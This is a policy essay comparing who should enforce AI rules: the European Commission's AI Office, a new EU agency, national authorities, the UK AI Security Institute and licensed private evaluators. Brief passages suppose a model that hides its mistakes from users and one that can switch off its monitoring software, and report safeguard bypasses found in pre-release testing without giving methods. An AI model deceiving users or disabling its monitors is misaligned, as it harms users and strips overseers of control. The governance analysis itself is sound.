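The July 2026 implementing regulation shows both a benefit and a risk of having the same institution write the rules and test the models. The Commission, which would be doing the testing, wrote the rules on access, and they cover practical obstacles such as logging and slow connections in detail. But it also used the regulation to give itself the power to order interim measures. Under the AI Act, the Commission was supposed to write detailed rules on evaluations and on the procedure for fines, so a developer could argue in court that it had no authority to add a power to keep models off the market. A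 committee of national representatives examined the text, which is some protection, but an agency would have had to persuade another body to grant it the same power.

Zenner and Koomen reply that the rules will be two years old by the time their agency starts, but the dates support them less than it seems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act. An agency that opened in January 2028 would start work five months after that deadline, and before the Commission had to finish its first review of the AI Office's powers. Their argument would be stronger if the agency opened in 2030.

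Bruegel accepts that an agency for AI may become desirable once the rules are more stable, but it does not say how anyone would recognise that moment. The rules keep changing largely because the technology does, and AI will continue to change, so the argument, taken literally, could postpone an agency forever. Waiting could also mean missing the current negotiations on the EU's long-term budget, and Koomen told Euronews that the next opportunity "will only come in seven years".

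A better answer to Bruegel is that an agency can share its expertise with the Commission. Under Zenner and Koomen's plan, policy staff would stay in the Commission, and the agency's yearly assessment of new risks would inform their work. Novelli and colleagues cite research suggesting that most EU agencies keep strong ties to the Commission department closest to their work. The EU's financial supervisory agencies already have a substantial role in setting technical standards.

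This answer is incomplete, because the staff who moved to the agency would be the ones who had examined models and read companies' files, and an annual report is a slow way to pass on what they learned. Close ties would help, but they would also let the Commission influence the agency informally. Writing in 2024, before the AI Office had any powers to use, Novelli and colleagues preferred a hybrid in which a Commission department works with one or more agencies at arm's length, because they thought it would balance the strengths and weaknesses of the other designs.

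Bruegel's argument from changing rules is a good reason to keep the development of standards and testing methods close to the Commission for now, because people deciding how to measure a new kind of risk benefit from working near those who write the rules. It is a weaker reason to keep every investigation there. For example, investigating whether a developer lied in its answers under Article 91 does not require working near the rule-writers, because what counts as a false answer is unlikely to change with the technology.

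### A duty of independence

The EU treaties already require the Commission to be independent. Commissioners may "neither seek nor take instructions" from any government or other body, and Parliament wanted almost the same rule for the head of its AI Office in 2023. An agency created by an ordinary law would have weaker protection in one respect, because lawmakers can amend a law far more easily than a treaty.

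Supporters of an agency complain that EU law shields national regulators from politicians but not the Commission's own enforcers, and this duty does not resolve that complaint. The treaty protects the Commission as a whole from outside instructions, but it does not protect AI Office officials from a commissioner who wants to help a trade negotiation or a European company.

The Commission's role has also changed since the treaties first gave it this duty. Bruegel describes the early Commission as a technocratic body that drew its legitimacy from being distant from politics. Since then, it has taken on ambitious climate and technology goals and uses trade and defence policy to increase the EU's influence. In 2025 Bruegel concluded that the Commission could not be both a political body and a credible watchdog. Bruegel later advised leaving AI enforcement with the Commission because it thinks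 that, for the moment, losing the expertise would do more harm than the political pressure does, not because it considers the Commission independent.

### Experience with fines and platforms

A more practical argument is that the Commission already knows how to fine large technology companies, and few new agencies could match its legal experience in their first years. The Commission can impose penalties of up to 10% of worldwide turnover under the Digital Markets Act, or 20% for repeated breaches, and up to 6% under the Digital Services Act. In September 2024 the EU's top court upheld the Commission's €2.4 billion competition fine against Google and its order that Apple pay back €13 billion in state aid.

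Some of the Commission's experience enforcing the Digital Services Act may transfer to AI. Within months of the Act's rules for the largest platforms taking effect in August 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X, and cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. Lawfare argues that they still mattered, because platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality began to take it seriously. But it adds that the Commission's platform team had more staff and years of experience with competition cases, which the AI Office lacks.

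Zenner and Koomen think the Commission's fines are too small. They cite a report that Google earned enough to cover its €2.4 billion fine in fourteen days, and they doubt that the €120 million fine against X in 2025 was large enough to change the company's behaviour. They want sustained and predictable enforcement instead of occasional fines. Their criticism of the Commission's record is fair, but moving the power to an agency would not by itself make fines larger, because lawmakers set the ceilings. To do better, the agency would have to bring cases faster or more consistently.

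Court review gives companies some protection against unfair treatment. Under Article 101, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine on a model developer. Court review offers much less protection against leniency, because the court has no fine to review if the Commission never opens a case.

The Commission's defenders also argue that AI, platform and competition cases overlap, so one institution should handle them together. Zenner and Koomen report that Commission insiders often make this point. Bruegel makes the same argument for the Digital Markets Act, which grew out of competition cases. If separate bodies enforced the Act and competition law, they could find it harder to coordinate and might bring charges against a company twice for the same conduct. Bruegel does not rely on this argument for AI, where the link to competition law is looser.

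The link to platform law is closer, particularly when one business runs both a model and a platform. In January 2026, sexualised images of women and minors made with the chatbot Grok flooded X. The previous August, X had sent the Commission an assessment of the risks of harmful content on its platform, as the Digital Services Act requires. According to Bruegel, the assessment did not mention that people might misuse Grok to make sexualised deepfakes of minors. Officials who could compare a platform's risk assessment with tests of the model behind its chatbot would be well placed to notice such an omission.

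In principle the Commission could do this easily, since the AI Office and the unit that enforces the Digital Services Act belong to the same department. But Zenner and Koomen criticise these teams' coordination on deepfakes, the problem that Grok caused. They give no source or details, so it is hard to know whether the difficulty was a lack of staff, a disagreement about the law or a failure of management. Even if they are right, the problem may be easier to fix inside one department than between two institutions, because a director-general can order two units to share a case.

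A new agency for AI alone could make coordination worse, because it would add another body that had to work with the Commission's platform and competition teams. CERRE's plan for one agency responsible for several laws would largely avoid this.

### What the Commission and industry groups have said

The Commission has presented its new powers as a continuation of its existing work. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, it said that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". The AI Office had spent the previous year in "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, most of which had signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet the Act's requirements. The Office planned to continue these talks, perhaps more intensively, and to use its formal powers when they were not enough.

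This approach suits a field in which both sides are still working out what good risk management looks like. A developer may admit a weakness more readily to officials who have helped it solve problems before, and a new agency would have to rebuild those relationships. But the public cannot easily judge talks held in private, or tell an official who went easy on a company for political reasons from one who patiently persuaded it to improve. Lawfare warns that if early dialogues produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the office is reluctant to confront them. It suggests that the office could instead send information requests to every company that signed the code, so that checks become routine and no company can treat a request as an accusation.

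CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, and DigitalEurope, another industry association, backed moving some enforcement to the AI Office for consistency, according to Creatives Unite's *EU Moves to Strengthen AI Watchdog While Curbing Its Powers* (2026). They were less happy with the wider package of amendments then under negotiation, which they thought favoured smaller companies and did too little about overlapping laws.

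Their support does not settle whether the office should stay inside the Commission, because lawmakers at the time were choosing between the AI Office and national authorities. A company that would rather deal with one enforcer than 27 could also get that from an independent agency.

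## The case for national authorities

When the Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021, it treated AI systems much like other products. National authorities already checked toys, lifts and medical devices on sale in their countries, so the draft made them responsible for AI systems too. A European board, chaired by the Commission, would have helped them apply the rules consistently.

Much of that design survived in the final Act, which made the Commission responsible for general-purpose models but left most AI systems to the member states. Marcelin cites researchers who think the decentralised part still dominates. The case for national authorities is therefore strongest where AI is already in use, in banks, hospitals and personnel departments. It still matters for frontier models because most people use a model only through a system built on it.

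### Local knowledge and local control

In March 2025 the Irish government chose a "distributed model", in which existing regulators supervise AI in the sectors they already know. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a research paper for the Irish parliament (Lynch and Davis, 2026), lists 15 authorities, including the Central Bank, the media regulator and the Workplace Relations Commission.

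Suppose a recruitment tool marks down applicants who have taken time off to look after children. The Workplace Relations Commission already hears discrimination cases under Irish law. The Commission would have to learn how the tool works, but a central AI body would have to learn the employment law of Ireland and 26 other countries. Most of the complaints and evidence would also be in the local language.

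Even a central enforcer needs national help. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets AI Office officials enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the office must apply to a national judge, who checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive. If the company obstructs the officials, the national authority has to help, with the police if necessary.

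Governments also want to keep control of AI in policing, border management and finance, because police systems hold secret information and financial supervisors already examine how banks decide who gets a loan. In Ireland, the Central Bank supervises AI in financial firms, and the Data Protection Commission supervises the most sensitive uses by police, border officials and courts. The drawback is that the state may end up judging itself. A government that has bought a facial recognition system for its police has little wish to see another public body declare the system unlawful, so the supervisor's independence matters more here than for an AI shopping assistant.

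Another argument is that 27 enforcers are harder to capture than one. A company that persuades one national authority to drop a case may still face action from the others, but persuading a central office would make it safe across the Union. This argument holds only if the other authorities have the power to act, and in data protection they often do not.

The EU treaties also favour national action through the principle of subsidiarity, under which the Union should act only where member states cannot achieve a goal well enough alone. The principle supports national supervision much more strongly for a tool that ranks job applicants in one country than for a frontier model, which is the same in Lisbon and Helsinki and can cause the same harm in both.

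### The data-protection record

The EU has already tried national enforcement against large technology companies, under its data protection law, the GDPR. In cross-border cases, the authority of the country where a company has its main EU base takes the lead, under a system called the "one-stop shop". Many of the largest technology companies have their main EU base in Ireland, so Ireland's authority became the lead enforcer against much of the industry, in a country that depends heavily on the same companies for jobs and tax.

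In a case against WhatsApp, the Irish authority proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Other national authorities objected, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, ordered the Irish authority to reconsider. In September 2021 the Irish authority fined WhatsApp €225 million. The other authorities were able to correct the lenient proposal only because the board could issue a binding decision.

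The AI Act has no one-stop shop for AI systems. An authority can act against a system on sale in its own country, wherever the maker is based, so no single country can protect a company everywhere. But the Act's board can only advise and coordinate. The Commission can settle disputes over a measure that an authority has taken, but if an authority takes no measures, there is nothing for the Commission to settle. The Act therefore protects the Union rather poorly when several regulators fail to act, although it works fairly well against the capture of a single regulator.

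Inaction by national authorities is a realistic worry. GDPR fines vary widely between countries, which suggests that some authorities do little, and preparation for the AI Act has also been uneven. In March 2026, most member states were not yet on the Commission's list of national contact points. A missing country may still have chosen its authorities, but companies and other regulators had no official contact point for it.

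The European Parliament and Council wrote in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus that late national preparations and late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices. They also gave governments an extra year, until August 2027, to open their sandboxes. The slowest governments therefore have more time to hire staff before their hardest work begins.

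### A test of strength between Brussels and the capitals

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed, in the Digital Omnibus, that the AI Office take over supervision of AI systems built on their developer's own models and of those inside the largest platforms and search engines. The Commission already supervised the models and the platforms. Without the change, up to 27 national authorities would have supervised a chatbot while the AI Office supervised the model behind it.

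In January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* that Italy, Germany and other governments objected to the centralization plan because they thought it would undermine their own regulators. They wanted to limit the Commission's new powers, clarify who was responsible for what, and keep sensitive areas out of the plan.

The governments then rewrote the text in the Council under the Cypriot presidency. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, the first compromise obliged the AI Office to open proceedings whenever it reasonably suspected a breach, while the second only allowed it to launch an investigation. The second also let companies decline a "simple request" for information, though they risked a fine if they answered with distorted data, but it strengthened the office's powers of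 inspection.

Removing the duty to open cases gave the Commission more freedom, even though it looks like a defeat for the AI Office. Suppose the United States threatened tariffs over a case against an American chatbot company. Under the first draft, the Commission could have replied that the law left it no choice, much as Bruegel hopes an independent agency could, whereas the second draft would let it put off opening the case. Governments that wanted to restrain the office therefore also made it easier for the office to give way to pressure, including pressure from them. However, a strict duty could have led a small office to spend its time on minor cases, so a duty limited to serious suspected breaches might have been a better compromise.

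Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July. It keeps the Council's wording, so the office "may" start an investigation when it has reasonable grounds for suspicion. The table shows how the regulation divides the work.

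| What needs supervising | Who supervises the company that made it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot from the company that built its model, or from another company in the same group | AI Office |
| An AI system inside one of the largest online platforms or search engines | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool that a start-up has built on another company's model | National authorities |
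| AI in a medical device, even if one company made both the model and the device | National authorities |
| A safety system for a power or water network, even if its maker also built the model | National authorities |
| A system for use by courts, even if its maker also built the model | National authorities |

The regulation also leaves member states to supervise certain systems supplied by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities still supervise most organisations that use AI systems made by others. For example, if an employer uses a model developer's recruitment tool, the national authority supervises the employer and the AI Office supervises the developer.

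Both sides got much of what they wanted. The AI Office gained supervision of the systems closest to frontier models, and the governments kept those closest to state power and to sectors that already have regulators. The weak point is that who supervises a system often depends on who built the model rather than on how dangerous the system is. If a model's developer and a start-up each built a recruitment tool on that model, both tools could make the same mistakes, but the AI Office would supervise the developer's tool while up to 27 national authorities could supervise the start-up's.

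A national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can ask the office to look into it. Suppose the Dutch authority thinks a popular chatbot is giving children dangerous advice. It must name the company, describe the facts and identify the rules it thinks the company has broken. The office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. This check is useful because the office cannot quietly ignore a well-founded request. But the regulation does not require anyone to publish the office's reasons, and if the office refuses, the Dutch authority cannot take over the case against the chatbot's maker.

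Before banning, restricting or recalling a system, the office must notify the national authorities concerned, but it does not need their consent. A government could still complain through political channels, and the Commission might listen if it needs that government's vote on other laws.

### Independence inside the member states

National supervision may only change which politicians are involved in enforcement, and does not by itself take enforcement away from politicians. Under Article 70 of the AI Act, each member state must make one of its named authorities the single point of contact for the public and other regulators. It must also give its authorities enough money, technology and staff, including permanent staff who understand AI, cybersecurity and fundamental rights in depth.

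The article also requires the authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias, but it does not require them to be separate from the government. Ireland's list of 15 authorities includes the enterprise and transport ministers, as well as the Health Service Executive, which runs the public health service and may therefore use the kind of AI systems it oversees. The GDPR is stricter and requires data protection authorities to act with "complete independence".

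Irish campaigners wanted something closer to the data protection model. Under the government's early plans, a national AI office would have been part of the enterprise department. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked instead for an independent body with its own budget, a commissioner and enough technical experts, according to RTÉ's *Call for national AI office to be independent of government*. By February 2026 the government had moved in that direction by proposing a statutory body in its outline of the law, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI Office will be statutory independent body* (2026).

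In May the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission told a parliamentary committee that the planned oversight risked being "insufficiently independent" and short of resources, according to IHREC's *Commission urges legislators to seize critical opportunity to promote effective regulation* (2026). On 9 June parliament's AI committee made 39 recommendations, chiefly for a standalone state agency with its own budget and expertise. FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026), which draws on RTÉ's reporting, describes this as an alternative to a unit of the enterprise department. The February outline had already dropped the idea of a departmental unit, so the real dispute by June was over how independent a separate body would be.

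The government published its bill ten days later. The Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, passed it without amendment, according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026), and the president signed it on 21 July. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026) called the new AI Office of Ireland an "independent statutory body", which accurately describes its legal form. Under the *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (Oireachtas, 2026), the office can sue and be sued in its own name, own property with the consent of two ministers, and perform its functions independently, "subject to this Act".

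Those last words matter, because other parts of the Act give the enterprise minister a good deal of influence:

- The minister appoints all seven board members. A public appointments body normally has to recommend the candidates, but the minister could choose the first board without it.
- Board members serve for up to five years, and the minister can reappoint them without a new competition.
- The minister can remove a member for reasons such as neglect of duty or misbehaviour.
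- The board needs the minister's consent to appoint the chief executive, and the office needs the approval of two ministers for its staff.
- The minister can direct the office in writing to follow government policy on AI.

The minister must put each direction before parliament and cannot direct the office's decisions on fines or its coordination of other regulators. The minister can direct its promotion of AI, its public information work and any functions the minister later gives it. After the Act passed, Matheson reported that the government also intended to make the office a market surveillance authority, which would supervise some AI systems itself. The Act's wording might then let a minister direct some of that supervision, since it expressly protects only the fines and the coordination.

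The committee therefore got a standalone body, but with weaker safeguards than the campaigners had asked for. Stronger safeguards would not have removed every doubt, since Ireland's Data Protection Commission has far more formal independence and still has a reputation for leniency. The AI office may get the same reputation. In November 2026 a music industry witness told Irish politicians that people abroad see the country as light-touch on AI because it relies on technology companies, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland seen as light touch on AI regulation* (2026). One member of parliament called the remarks "fairly charged". They are weak evidence about enforcement, since the office was less than four months old and the music industry is in a copyright dispute with AI companies. But if foreign governments distrust the regulator, it will have more difficulty persuading them to leave cases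 to it.

Spain acted earlier and gave more of the work to a single agency, AESIA, which Lynch and Davis note was the first AI supervisory agency in the EU. It supervises systems on sale, acts as the contact point for the rest of the EU and helps small companies innovate. One agency can hire a team of AI specialists more easily than 15 sector regulators can each hire their own. But AESIA is attached to the ministry in charge of digital policy, so it is not fully independent of the government.

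Italy relied on two existing government agencies. Under its AI law of September 2025, the Agency for Digital Italy approves private assessors and the National Cybersecurity Agency supervises most systems on sale. The cybersecurity agency's staff have technical skills that few sector regulators can match, but the prime minister appoints its head, so a citizen who complains about an AI system bought by a ministry must trust a body close to the prime minister.

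The national powers that Italy and others defended during the talks on the Digital Omnibus did not always belong to independent regulators. A company worried about politics in Brussels may be no better off supervised by a minister in Rome or Dublin.

### What national bodies could do about frontier models

National authorities are badly placed to set thresholds. If 27 EU countries each set their own, a developer would have to follow the lowest one or withdraw from the countries with the strictest rules. Governments already have a say through the Council, which can object to a change that the Commission makes by delegated act. A national authority with good evidence that the threshold is wrong would do better to send that evidence to the AI Office than to set its own threshold.

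Testing the models 27 times would also be a poor use of scarce specialists, and keeping a copy of a model's weights in every capital would give thieves 27 places to steal them from. A few countries could still contribute a great deal. In January 2025 France announced an institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, which brings together existing public bodies without creating a new legal entity. The Digital Omnibus lets the AI Office appoint experts and investigative teams from national authorities, if those authorities agree, to help it supervise AI systems. The office could build joint teams, for example to find out whether a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Estonian or Maltese. The EU has 24 official languages, and a team in Brussels is unlikely to have a skilled tester for each.

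National authorities are more useful for assessing large-scale risks, because much of the harm will first appear in their records. A labour inspectorate may notice that several recruitment tools reject the same kinds of people, and a school authority may see pupils in many towns relying on the same faulty answers. Ireland's new office must keep a register of prohibited AI practices, serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and AI systems in critical infrastructure. If every country recorded incidents the same way, the AI Board could look for patterns that no single authority would notice.

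The current rules on incidents do not fully support this. When a high-risk system under the AI Office causes a serious incident, its maker reports to the office, which must pass the information to the country where the maker or its legal representative is based. If a system made by a Dublin company harmed people in Portugal, the office would have to send the report to the Irish authority but would not be required to send a copy to Portugal.

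## The case for specialist institutes and accredited private evaluators

The Commission can punish the companies whose models it tests, and so could the agency that Zenner and Koomen propose. Another view is that one body should test models and a different one should decide what to do about the results. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a system in which government institutes and other outside testers would examine a model before its release. A regulator would then use their results to decide whether the company could release the model or first had to add safeguards or run more tests.

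An institute that only does science may recruit people who would never join a regulator, and companies may show it things they would rather not show a body that can fine them.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 without an Act of Parliament. The institute is part of a government department, not a separate legal entity, so a prime minister can move it at will. In July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the science and technology department that housed the institute and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports him and his ministers (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

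The AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office lists only slightly more people in total, and several of its units do other work. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), Bloomberg calls AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has attracted top specialists despite paying less than private companies, and credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. Several other countries' institutes use its testing software, Inspect.

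AISI is part of the government but has still published some unwelcome findings. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that, in AISI's tests, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). In November AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). These findings were more awkward for AI developers than for ministers, so AISI's independence would be tested more if it found that a system the government had just bought for its hospitals was unsafe.

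The institute is also very close to the prime minister. Until the end of September 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also his adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to his AI taskforce, whose aims include economic growth. Her two roles mean the testers' warnings can reach the prime minister quickly, but they make it harder to tell where scientific advice ends and government policy begins. In September, by contrast, Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that it had waited almost two months for confirmation of a meeting it had requested.

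### Why companies might tell a scientist more

AISI cannot make a company hand over a model. Supporters see this as an advantage because developers have less to fear from being honest with the institute.

Suppose a company's engineers notice, a week before a launch, that their new model sometimes hides its mistakes from users. A report to the EU's AI Office could become evidence in a case that ends with a heavy fine, so the company's lawyers will want to read it first. The engineers could tell AISI without risking a fine, and they may get help from people who have seen the same problem in a rival's model. AISI would probably hear about the problem sooner and in more detail than the AI Office would.

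Some evidence supports this. Leading developers let AISI test their models before release for years, though no law required it. But they may have had other motives. The institute finds flaws that companies would otherwise have to find themselves, and companies may hope that cooperating will persuade Parliament that legislation is unnecessary. If the second motive matters, cooperation depends on a believable threat of regulation, and a government that promised never to legislate would weaken its own institute.

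Cooperation also gives AISI no say in what happens after a test. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that, according to a member of the House of Lords, AISI found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, and Anthropic released them anyway. Some of the weaknesses could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The releases were not necessarily reckless, since Anthropic may have fixed the worst flaws in time, but it alone decided whether the fixes were good enough.

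### Seventeen days without access

The main objection to voluntary access is that it can be withdrawn, as happened in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan reported that an official told Politico the policy applied "because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

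The White House then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again give AISI early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. On 12 October the British government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the US government.

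Even seventeen days can be most of the period in which a pre-release test is useful. The episode also revealed a weakness that the usual argument about voluntary access overlooks. A foreign government asked the companies to stop, although they had not fallen out with AISI, and the companies had no legal duty to AISI they could cite in refusing.

A British law might not have solved this problem. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations, so a law requiring testing before a model went on sale in the UK would not have applied. The EU, which can now compel access, has a similar difficulty with models that developers keep out of the European market. A legal power to compel access would help a country most with models that companies want to sell there.

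### Proposals to give AISI legal powers

In July 2025 a member of parliament asked whether the government would give AISI statutory powers. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). That approach suits a recruitment tool better than a frontier model, whose dangerous abilities may appear before anyone builds a product on it.

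Pressure for a law grew in 2026. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British AI law, including no statutory powers for model access, no independent checks on safety claims and no power to stop a dangerous model. In the Lords, the critic of Anthropic's releases wanted AISI itself to be able to delay or prevent a launch.

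The government has taken some steps in this direction. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In October ministers proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill to let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Smith describes the government's discretion under the clause as very broad, which is a reason for Parliament to specify who may use the power and when, especially as AISI is now part of the prime minister's department.

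Companies would reportedly confide less in AISI if it could block a launch. A legal right to test their models need not have the same effect. British air accident investigators can compel witnesses to give evidence, but they do so to find causes and do not prosecute airlines or pilots. Parliament could likewise give AISI the right to test models and leave any penalties to a regulator. Developers would still worry that a bad result might reach the regulator, so Parliament would have to specify in law which findings AISI must pass on.

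### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Like AISI, it has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025, the Trump administration changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and gave it a greater role in promoting American industry.

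In the United States, however, a voluntary request from the government can be hard to refuse. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request, and hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). In practice the government was deciding who could use a model. A company that disagreed with such a request would have no formal decision to appeal, and the public would have no published test results to compare with the request.

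Two proposals in Congress would give the arrangement a firmer legal basis. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would have CAISI license private evaluators to examine frontier models twice a year. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would have the Department of Commerce license the evaluators and CAISI develop standards for evaluations. Neither had become law by October, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

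### Private evaluators with a public licence

Both proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a public authority licenses to check whether AI systems meet set requirements. The idea appeals to governments because they could draw on many more testers than they could employ, and several American states have already legislated. The table draws on Kalkar and colleagues.

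| Law or proposal | Who approves the evaluators | Do developers need an evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 (passed September 2026) | The state's Government Operations Agency | No |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 (passed May 2026) | Department of Consumer Protection, which can choose up to five for a pilot | No, but a company that passes gets some help with evidence in civil lawsuits |
| Illinois, SB 315 (enacted July 2026) | The law names nobody, but auditors must be competent and financially independent | Yes, every year from 2028 for large frontier developers |
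| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Department of Commerce | Yes, every six months for very large frontier developers |

California and Illinois have each passed only part of a complete scheme. California will license evaluators but won't require developers to use them. In Illinois, developers will have to hire auditors, who won't need approval from any public body. An Illinois developer could choose an evaluator licensed in California, but neither law requires it to.

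Kalkar and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluation organisations, propose a fuller design. An oversight body would license evaluators for particular kinds of work, so that a firm qualified to test classroom tutors could not automatically test hacking abilities. The body would inspect samples of their work and could withdraw a licence. It would not test models itself, because it would then be licensing its own competitors. The June draft in Congress breaks this rule, since CAISI would both license private evaluators and test models.

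A separate fund administrator would then choose and pay an evaluator for each job. Before testing began, the evaluator would write down the question, the version of the system, the methods and the access it needed. If the company refused access, an arbitrator could make a binding decision. If information was still missing, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This is sensible because a company could otherwise improve its result by hiding the worst evidence.

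The company and the oversight body would receive the full report. A regulator or court would see it if the company had to correct something, and standards bodies and policymakers would receive anonymous findings combined from many evaluations. The public would get a short statement of what the evaluator had tested, the overall result and its limits. A customer could learn that a model had failed without learning exactly how to exploit the flaw.

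### When the tested company pays

At present, developers usually decide whether to have an outside evaluation, and they choose and pay the evaluator. Suppose a developer plans to release four models in a year and pays £1 million for each evaluation. Its evaluator finds a serious flaw in the first model and reports it plainly. The developer can then take the other three models to a more lenient firm, which would cost the first evaluator £3 million in fees. Other evaluators will notice, so standards can fall even if the developer never bribes or threatens anyone.

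Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk.

Under the pooled-fund remedy, the law would make developers pay fees in advance into a common fund, with higher fees for more complex evaluations. In the example, the developer would pay its £4 million whatever the evaluators found. The administrator would assign the work, so an evaluator's future contracts would not depend on how harsh or lenient its reports were. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. Evaluators could not sell the companies advice on fixing the problems they found.

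Contributions to a fund of this kind have to be compulsory. Meta paid $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, but the board still depends on Meta to add money. Kalkar and colleagues would instead model the fund on the statutory fees that American public companies pay for the oversight of their auditors and that drug companies pay for the review of new medicines.

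Neither system is a close precedent for the proposal. Public companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and the fees support only the body that oversees those auditors. Drug companies' fees pay for reviews by a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration. The proposal would go further than the first system by taking the choice of evaluator away from the company but, unlike the second, would leave the testing to private firms. It may still work, but it has no long record of success.

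The fund would also give its administrator a lot of power. An administrator who disliked an evaluator's findings could give that evaluator less work, and a government that wanted gentler reports could try to influence who became administrator. The rules on appointment, dismissal and budgets that matter for a standalone agency would matter for the fund too.

A fund can make evaluators financially independent, but they may still think like the staff of the companies they examine. Qualified evaluators are few, and many share friends and opinions about AI with those staff. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that this could produce a "monoculture" in which everyone overlooks the same dangers.

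### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like" privileges and access to models before release in September 2026, after public and political pressure. Anthropic then set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture.

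The promise has already led to tensions over publishing findings, which Kalkar and colleagues see as a threat to the evaluators' independence. They also question how good the work can be when evaluators have limited information and time.

An evaluator with an employee's access can read internal discussions, question engineers and watch how the company uses a model before anyone outside has it, none of which a tester with only the finished model can do. Watching internal use is particularly valuable because a model can cause harm inside a company long before its release. British MPs listed the lack of controls on such use among their ten gaps.

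Embedded evaluators have access similar to that of the examiners whom American supervisors station inside large banks, but they lack the examiners' authority. A bank examiner works for a public supervisor that can order the bank to change its behaviour, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. An evaluator invited in by a company can criticise what it finds but cannot order the company to do anything, and it stays only as long as its agreement with the company lasts.

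A company might insist on removing confidential passages from a report or on delaying its publication. Redaction is reasonable in principle, since a report should not show criminals how to get around a safeguard, but readers cannot check how a company uses it. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model can switch off the software that monitors it. If the company removed the discovery itself to protect its own interests, readers would see only a gap, just as they would if it had removed only the technical steps to protect the public. Delays can do similar damage, because a report that appears a month after a launch cannot inform the decision to launch.

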